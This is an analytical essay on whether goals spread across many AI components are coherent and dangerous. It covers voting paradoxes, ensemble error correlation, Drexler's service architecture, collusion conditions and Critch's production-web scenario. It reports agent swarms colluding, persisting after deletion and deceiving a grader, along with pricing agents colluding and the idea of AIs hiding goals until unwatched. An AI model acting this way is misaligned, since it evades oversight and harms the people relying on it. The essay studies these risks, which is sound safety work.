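The models vote on every proposed move. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the committee's preferences form a cycle even though each model's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, as *Beyond Arrow* (2026) recounts. The problem resembles the discursive dilemma but involves preferences instead of judgments.

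A broker can exploit the cycle. Suppose the company rents from C. The broker offers to move it to B for $10, and the price and speed models vote in favour. The broker then offers A for another $10, which the price and reliability models accept, and then C for another $10, which the speed and reliability models accept. The company is back with C and has paid $30, and the broker can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Each model, deciding alone, would have refused one of the three offers.

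Such cycles require a particular pattern of disagreement, and if each model ranked the providers at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce one. But a committee in a cycle can hardly have a goal in the sense of tending towards one outcome, since it will switch away from any provider it chooses.

A designer could stop the pump by having the system compare the options only once, in a fixed order. If the code compares A with B and then the winner with C, the company ends up with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. The choice is now stable, but it depends on the order written into the code, which the programmer may have thought unimportant.

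### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't solve the problem. He considered rules that turn members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and he set three conditions. The rule must work for every combination of rankings, it must put X above Y whenever every member does, and the group's ranking of X and Y must depend only on how the members rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions and always give a consistent ranking are those that follow one member whatever the others prefer.

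Livson and Prokopenko (2025) strengthened this result in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. They showed that keeping Arrow's other conditions leads to a cycle that includes every option, so the group's preferences identify no best or worst option.

This doesn't make every team of models incoherent. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) treats agents' answers as preferences and concludes from Arrow's theorem that no optimal way of combining them exists. That seems too strong for problems with a right answer, where the aim is to find that answer as often as possible. The theorem also covers every possible combination of rankings, and a real team may never produce the ones that cause problems. For example, if the providers differed only in price, and each model ranked them by how close they were to its ideal price, majority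 voting among the three would produce no cycle.

Another way out is to collect more than rankings. Suppose each model scores the providers from 0 to 10 and code adds up the scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price model | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed model | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Reliability model | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 14 |

The models rank the providers exactly as before, but the system now prefers B to A and A to C. The broker can sell it a move to B, but no further moves. None of the three models has this ranking, so a preference can come from several components together and still be as consistent as a single agent's. The ranking depends on how the code weighs the scores. If price counted double, A would win with 25 points to B's 22. A model that exaggerated its scores would also gain influence.

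The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a fully coherent group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, given three assumptions. The members and the group all maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The members agree about those probabilities, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. This result makes Arrow's theorem less discouraging than it first appears, because a system that can compare the strength of its components' preferences has a way to combine them consistently. Harsanyi's theorem does not show, however, that any actual group is coherent.

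### Components with a veto

The company could also let each model veto a move. Every move the broker offered would have made one model worse off, so the company would have stayed with C. It would also have stayed with A or B if it had started there.

John Wentworth generalised this idea in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is a committee choosing a pizza, in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must agree to any change. The committee will accept either topping in place of plain cheese, but it won't swap one for the other. Its preferences are incomplete, because it neither ranks the two toppings nor is indifferent between them. No series of trades can leave it with the same pizza and less money, because at least one of those trades would make a member worse off, and that member would veto it. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any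 preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles.

Vetoes avoid contradictions at the expense of persistence, because where this committee ends up depends on where it began.

Many writers on AI safety have cited "coherence theorems" to argue that a sufficiently advanced AI would have complete preferences, because anything that fails to maximise expected utility can be exploited. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the cited theorems don't prove that such agents can be exploited. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness. It doesn't establish that an agent who violates those axioms can be exploited.

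There are separate money-pump arguments for completeness, but Thornley thinks agents can escape them. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its lost wedding album. It might swap the egg for the album, then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If its other preferences are consistent and it can foresee the offers, this policy never forces it to act against its preferences.

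This seems right for a single agent with a memory. In a composite system, one model might approve the first swap and another the second, in separate sessions. If neither had a record of what the system had turned down, they could lose the dollar even though each choice was reasonable. Such a system needs a shared log to follow Thornley's policy. The log would also limit the damage from the cycling vote, because code could block payment for a return to any provider the company had already left.

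Even a committee that never loses money may miss chances to gain. Wentworth came to think that this undermined his earlier argument, and *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) explains why with another pizza:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John's utility | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they will get one offer per evening, to replace mushroom with anchovy on 100 evenings and anchovy with pepperoni on 50 others. Before the offers arrive, John agrees to give up his veto on a random half of his 100 evenings, and David agrees to give up his on all 50. They will eat anchovy as often as before, but they will have 50 more pepperoni pizzas and 50 fewer mushroom ones, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. By repeating such contracts, components with vetoes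 could turn themselves into a system with a single, complete set of preferences.

The contract works only if both men expect roughly the same offers and can agree on how to share the gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* sums up the remaining disagreement by noting that many systems avoid guaranteed losses, but fewer take every guaranteed gain. Two language models that each see one request at a time won't negotiate such a contract. But a developer could produce the same effect by training them together on the team's results, so training whole teams may make their preferences more complete.

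### How voting reduces random variation

Condorcet also gave the best-known argument in favour of voting. His jury theorem, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it, concerns an odd number of voters who choose between two answers. If they are equally reliable, are right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. Take five voters who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that at least three are right is

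10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

or about 68%. If the five always give the same answer as one another, the majority is right only 60% of the time, like a single voter.

Voting makes a group's answer more consistent, whether or not it is correct. If each of five independent voters is right only 40% of the time, their majority vote is right about 32% of the time. A composite system can therefore become more coherent while becoming less accurate.

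### Ants that ignored a decoy

When people or animals choose between two good options, adding an inferior third one can change which of the two they prefer. Voting would make this mistake worse, but ant colonies can avoid it. Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt tested this in 2009 on 26 colonies of acorn ants that needed a new nest. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, nest A had a dark interior, which ants like, but a large entrance that is harder to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The colonies split about equally between the two. Adding decoys had no effect, even though one like B but brighter could have made B look better by comparison.

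That experiment didn't test whether isolated ants would also have resisted the decoy. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave the same choice to isolated ants and whole colonies of a related species. The decoy changed the isolated ants' preference but not the colonies'.

Averaging can't explain this, because the decoy pushes every isolated ant in the same direction. Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony usually visits only one nest, so it can't compare nests. It recruits others more readily to a better nest. Researchers at the University of Bristol similarly argue that judging each nest against a fixed threshold avoids the cycles that comparisons can produce.

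Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, found evidence that isolated ants compare nests while colonies evaluate them in parallel. Isolated ants took longer to choose between two nests than to accept one, as one would expect if they compared them. Colonies took less time with two nests than with one, as one would expect if they settled on whichever nest first attracted enough ants. Colonies were no more accurate than isolated ants in this easy choice, as 18% of colonies and 16% of isolated ants ended up in the worse nest. But in earlier work with four good and four poor nests, isolated ants chose almost at random while colonies still chose well.

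Ant colonies are inconsistent in some situations. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) models groups whose members reinforce one another's choices, as ants on a scent trail do. The best strength of feedback depends on the number of options, so adding options can change the group's preference. Colonies' resistance to decoys seems to come from giving each ant a small part of the information. A designer could try the same with language models by having each one judge a single option against a fixed standard.

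### Random errors and consistent ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in AI models is random. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its results scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose that a report should be ten pages long:

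| What the system produces | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 pages | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 or 12 pages at random | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 10 or 14 pages at random | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Average length of four such 10-or-14-page reports | 4 | 1 | 20% |

Hägele and colleagues repeatedly gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, the same science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

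Harder questions usually take longer, which could explain the link between length and random errors, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still had more random errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments still don't establish the general conclusion that advanced AI will fail unpredictably more often than it will pursue a wrong goal. The experiments also used models from 2025, and newer ones can handle much longer tasks.

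A second objection is that the incoherence score measures the share of error that is random, which doesn't show how large the error is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model with tiny errors could get a very high incoherence score because its bias was even smaller, and that a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the score is undefined for a rock until someone says what the rock is supposed to achieve. That answers the rock example but not the main objection about the size of the error.

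The most relevant result for composite systems came from combining many answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions, then averaged its probabilities across groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in proportion to group size, and bias didn't change. The combined system made fewer errors, and a larger share of the remaining errors were consistent. The researchers note that combining answers is often impractical when an AI acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

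Feedback can reduce variation without repeated attempts. In the two-module heating system, each hour's heating halves the room's distance from the target of 20 degrees. Suppose random draughts also shift the temperature by about one degree an hour. Without the modules, the room would typically drift about 10 degrees from its starting temperature in 100 hours. With them, it would typically stay within about 1.2 degrees of 20. This distributed goal is highly coherent because the modules keep the disturbances from accumulating.

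### When the voters are copies

The jury theorem's conclusion depends on voters making independent mistakes, and copies of one model are far from independent. 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents gave a branch of their code the same name, which was harmless. But in a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told a swarm to have each agent build something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

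Such conformity can make a group very consistent but ineffective. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They all began requesting a place up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

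Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), models from three companies were each right about 60% of the time when making predictions about shares. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models' mistakes had been independent.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the problem more broadly with 174,384 votes from 28 models. Each vote approved or rejected something with a known answer, such as a piece of code or a factual claim. Repeated votes by one model had a median error correlation of 1.00, so taking the majority of three brought almost no benefit. For openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. Li and Hai show that, with equally good and equally correlated voters, adding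 more of them can raise the majority's accuracy only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is one voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If p is 0.6 and ρ is 0.6, the limit is about 63%. An endless supply of such voters would do worse than the five independent ones, who reach 68%.

These results are consistent with the large drop in variance when Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, because averaging removes only what differs between one model's attempts at a question. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the mistake is part of its bias, and averaging doesn't remove it.

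Panels of different models often fail to beat their best member:

| Task | Number of models | Majority correct | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Questions on Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

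The results for nine models come from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which calculates that the nine provided about as much information as two independent voters. The legal results come from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Comparing the panels with the best single model is a little unfair to the panels, because the best model can be identified only by marking the answers. On Kohli's first task, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so the panel beat a typical member.

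### What raises coherence and what lowers it

Contradictory choices are most likely when components with different priorities vote on one pair of options at a time and keep no record of earlier votes. Adding up scores with fixed weights or giving one component the final say prevents cycles. Copies that rank the options identically can't form a cycle either, but they do little to correct each other's mistakes. Random variation tends to build up over a long series of steps without checks. Independent components can average it out, and feedback can keep it small.

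Goals aren't less coherent merely because they are distributed. A system must be fairly consistent to count as having a distributed goal. A committee whose choices cycle is incoherent, but it has no distributed goal because it never settles on an outcome. The nightly permissions panel restores the same setting from any of eight starting points, which makes it more reliable than many single language models are on a hard task.

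Distributed goals are probably less stable than unified ones when someone replaces a part. A stricter reviewer would change the length the writing system settles on. A single model with the goal of writing twelve pages would still aim for twelve if a company replaced both reviewers.

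## Are distributed goals less dangerous than unified ones?

Much of the worry about very capable AI concerns an agent that has the wrong goal, understands that people would change that goal if they could, and therefore hides its plans and resists correction. If no component of a system represents the system's goal, no component has that reason to protect it. Such a goal may also seem less threatening than a single model's goal because replacing a part can change it. But a system can do harm without scheming, and it may be harder to stop if nobody is in charge of it.

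### Drexler's case for reassurance

Drexler's proposal to build AI from bounded services is also the fullest argument that dividing up intelligence makes it safer. *The Open Agency Model* applies the idea to language models. Suppose a company wants to build a factory. Several models propose plans, and others look for faults in them. People use these critiques to choose a plan. Separate agents carry it out step by step, each with a budget and a deadline, while other systems monitor the work and report back.

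A unified agent would hold the goal, make the plan and act on it within one system, so it could keep its plan secret. In the composite system, the planning models receive the goal as a prompt, so people can change the goal by changing the prompt. The planners have to write down their plans for other components to carry out, and people can reject a plan that is poorly explained. An agent with a small task, a fixed budget and a deadline also has little use for extra power.

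Limiting the information each component receives also helps. The model that designs the factory's ventilation can't pass on the company's bank details if it never receives them and can't work them out. Drexler points out that this holds however the components encode their messages, so an engineer can rely on it without understanding the models.

None of this requires weak models. Drexler stresses that the design describes roles, and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of them.

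The components might still cooperate against the company. Drexler's essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* sets out an argument about this that, by his account, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish around 1990. It lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few components | Many components |
| Some can collude even if others refuse | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
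| Similar models with similar aims | Different models, some with opposing aims |
| Free communication | A few fixed channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that few others observe |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Each component knows little beyond its task |

Drexler expects developers to choose many of the conditions on the right anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics produce better answers. How much the critics help depends on how independent they are. Suppose 20 critics examine a deceptive plan and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that all 20 miss it or stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies that always react alike, the chance is 90%. Li and Hai found that even models from different families share many of their errors, so real critics would probably fall in between.

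The OpenAI swarm of July 2026 is a rough test of Drexler's list. The swarm was large, which should have made collusion harder. But nearly all its agents ran on one model, they shared a message board, and they could continue without any that refused to join. In August, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the swarm. The incident fits Drexler's account of when collusion is easy, and it shows that a developer can create those conditions by accident, since OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately.

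Drexler expected harmful interactions between services to be routine. He thought researchers would therefore have plenty of experience with such failures instead of suddenly confronting one powerful agent. He also conceded that services able to do any task could build a dangerous unified agent for someone who wanted one.

### Would the services stay separate?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that it is hard to make powerful services safe individually, or to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

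Ngo's example was writing those comments, which required forming and continually revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. Ngo found it hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Developers might still build AI from modules, but if people have to understand what each module does, Ngo expected the result to be less competitive than systems that learn their own internal structure.

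Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice, and it may put all its services under one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Even without such a merger, something has to assign work to the services. A component that manages long projects would need a broad understanding of the world, and if it had a goal, it could use the services to pursue that goal even if each of them were perfectly bounded.

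In both scenarios, the danger comes from a goal that ends up in one component, usually the orchestrator. Ngo therefore mainly objects that a system of services won't stay distributed. Ngo thought a system that did stay distributed would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent.

Developments since 2019 support Ngo on one point. Carlini's compiler agents, like most of the teams in recent experiments, were copies of a general model that could have filled any role. Drexler had expected that optimising a system for one task would remove unrelated abilities. His later emphasis on roles allows for general models, but it loses the protection of components that can do only one thing.

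Soares presents a similar dilemma in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, in a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler who, he warns, may misrepresent the real one. Either the separate services fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and are irrelevant, or one of them has enough general intelligence to contain the whole problem of alignment. Soares expects an AI's abilities to spread suddenly to many new areas at some point, without its good behaviour spreading too. Dividing up the work wouldn't prevent this within a single service.

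Drexler replied to this passage that his argument doesn't assume limited intelligence, and that collusion would be fragile even among extremely intelligent systems, under conditions that are natural to set up. Critics answer that 20 systems much cleverer than their designers would see that they could all do better by cooperating, and would find a way to do so that the designers hadn't thought of. Drexler objects that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem".

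Nobody has proved that distributed goals are less dangerous than unified ones, or that they aren't. Soares's dilemma leaves out the fact that a model that controls its own plans and actions is in a much stronger position than an equally capable model that answers one question, keeps no memory of it, and has rivals looking for its mistakes. But Drexler's list doesn't show how difficult collusion would be for systems that capable. Experiments with current models have had mixed results. Anthropic's pricing agents kept colluding through a public board after they lost their private channel, but an alliance in one of Huang and colleagues' experiments ended early once favours cost money.

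Soares also thinks that separated services would arrive too late, because someone would build an unseparated system before the services could protect the world from it. Drexler would use the services for engineering, planning and simulated attacks to build strong defences first, which he calls "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor". Whether there would be time for this is a question about forecasts and politics, not about how the services are structured.

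### Processes that outlast their participants

A system with distributed goals may not resist correction as a unified agent would, but it may also lack a single place where people can correct it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. Its example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to divert that friend alone.

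Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains it in terms of roles. To understand where a market is heading, one should look at whether it has monopolies, unions and independent regulators, rather than what a particular firm may do.

The walkers all want to reach the restaurant, so theirs is a copied goal. Critch's main story, the production web, comes closer to a distributed one:

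1. Researchers publish a method for software that analyses a company and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that automate their management make deals faster. The others fall behind, which pushes them to automate too.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. They replace nearly all their workers, with generous retirement packages.
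4. Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records that would have shown them what the companies were doing.
5. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.
6. People eventually agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies too much to stop them.
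7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In Critch's second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, some banks automate and keep the companies as customers, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and prosper, so stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence. All three versions end in human extinction, because competition keeps favouring whatever produces more in less time.

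This can happen without any company changing its mind. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one automates everything and grows 10% a year, while the other is more cautious and grows 5%. After 30 years, the first is four times as large. As with the daisies on Daisyworld, each company's behavior affects its share of future activity. If a government closes the faster company, another can take its place.

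The story is an illustration rather than evidence, and its three versions end alike because Critch wrote them that way. It also doesn't explain why each company's software would help destroy the oxygen if it really served the shareholders, who need oxygen to live. Perhaps each company does too little of the damage to gain by stopping alone, as in overfishing. Or perhaps the software's objective never quite matched the shareholders' interests. Critch does describe the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks that developers tuned early on for productive business practices. If there was such a mismatch, some of the fault lies in the components, and better components would help.

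Critch recommends working on both. Developers can give AI systems strong preferences against marginalising or killing people, and governments and companies can reduce the pressure to compete. Critch also suggests looking for the feedback that keeps these processes going rather than treating them as agents.

### Do swarms develop larger aims?

Several reports warn of similar risks from groups of AI agents. Hammond and colleagues (2025) listed emergent agency among seven risk factors for such groups, warning of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual" (quoted in Anderson). Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argued that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, none of which has it alone. Safety researchers who prepare only for a single very capable model could then miss it. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*,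 Schroeder de Witt (2025) argues that researchers who study agents in isolation can't predict threats such as covert collusion, coordinated attacks and failures that spread from agent to agent.

These works mostly describe what could go wrong. Anderson predicts more specifically that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, and gives three reasons.

First, an agent with a large goal needs more resources than it can get alone, so it has more reason to recruit others into a swarm. This fits OpenAI's agents, which mostly looked for help after getting stuck. But they got stuck because many of their tasks were impossible, and their goal was only to pass a test. Anderson expects that as models improve, agents will usually get stuck because their goals are large. That is plausible, though a faulty test can leave an agent with a small goal just as stuck.

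Goals may also drift within a swarm. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, they have more reason to spread those that require more influence. Anderson calls this more speculative and concedes that OpenAI's swarm kept to the unambitious goal of passing its tests.

The third reason is that selection favors the most persistent and best hidden swarms, because they survive when people or accidents destroy the others. OpenAI's agents, for example, built new message boards after the company erased the first. Descriptions of the incident will almost certainly enter the training data of future models, which might make swarms more likely, though Anderson doesn't expect a large effect. The argument is weak where it moves from persistence to ambition, because a swarm could be extremely hard to get rid of and still have no goal beyond getting test answers.

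Formation and drift depend on goals that some agents hold and pass on, so they apply to copied and recorded goals. Of the three processes, only selection could favour a distributed goal as well, because an arrangement can survive without any agent wanting it to.

Anderson's warning about correlated failures is better supported, because copies of a model often behave alike. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving on any day. If their failures are independent, about one agent misbehaves on a typical day, and the company can learn from it. If all of them respond to the same rare trigger, the company will see no misbehavior for almost three years on average, and then all 1,000 agents will misbehave at once.

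The trigger could be an idea that agents pass to one another, or something in a place where they all work, such as a company's code repository. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to contain. But he suspects that the ideas likely to spread in real swarms are hard to simulate. This kind of failure doesn't require a lasting goal, distributed or unified, so a developer can't rule it out by showing that a model doesn't pursue the same hidden goal in every situation. Anderson recommends using models from a different family to monitor the agents.

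### Competence, persistence, concealment and correction

A system with a distributed goal usually has fewer ways of reaching it. If someone jams a switch, the nightly permissions panel keeps voting, whereas a single agent that wanted the same permissions could ask an engineer to repair the switch. Nobody has measured this difference in language models, because no experiment has clearly shown a distributed goal in them. The difference may also shrink when capable components produce the outcome while pursuing other goals. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, programs that each sought only their own profit kept prices high across a market. The companies in the production web, which is a hypothetical scenario, would plan far more skilfully than those programs.

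Whether a distributed or a unified goal is more persistent depends on what disturbs it. A distributed goal can survive the loss of almost any participant. The streaming company's pipeline would keep retaining customers after the company replaced all its specialists, whereas a unified agent stops pursuing its goal when it is switched off, unless it has copied itself or recruited others. However, a distributed goal is easier to disrupt by changing the connections between participants. If the company sent its rating form to former customers, the pipeline would let people leave, while an agent that wanted to keep them would look for another way to do so. The evidence for this comes from mathematical models such as Daisyworld and from invented examples. Critch's claim that whole economies behave like this is an argument rather than an empirical finding, although companies that cut safety standards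 to keep up with their rivals are a familiar example.

The best reason to fear distributed goals less is that no component can deliberately hide one. A component has to represent a goal to conceal it or to behave well until people stop watching, and by definition no component represents a distributed goal. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive a grader, but to pursue goals they could state.

A distributed goal can be hard to find even without deception, because an auditor has no lie to catch and no plan to read. Selection can also produce something like concealment. Suppose a regulator closes every cancellation service that attracts many complaints. The remaining services will include some that let people leave and some that trap them without their noticing, and neither kind needs to have planned for the regulator. This too is an argument, and no experiment on composite systems supports it yet.

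Evidence on correction is mostly indirect. Srinivasan and colleagues used a safety lead to correct teams, which did not resist, but those teams probably had no distributed goal. Some remedies may also conflict. Anderson notes that training agents to resist manipulation by other agents could make them hold more firmly to their current goals, which would make them harder for people to correct.

Once someone has found a distributed goal, how hard it is to correct depends largely on who controls the system. The streaming company could change its mailing list in an afternoon. But nobody owns the production web, and a country that slowed down its own companies would lose business to other countries. Correcting it would take an agreement among governments, and each would gain by breaking it.
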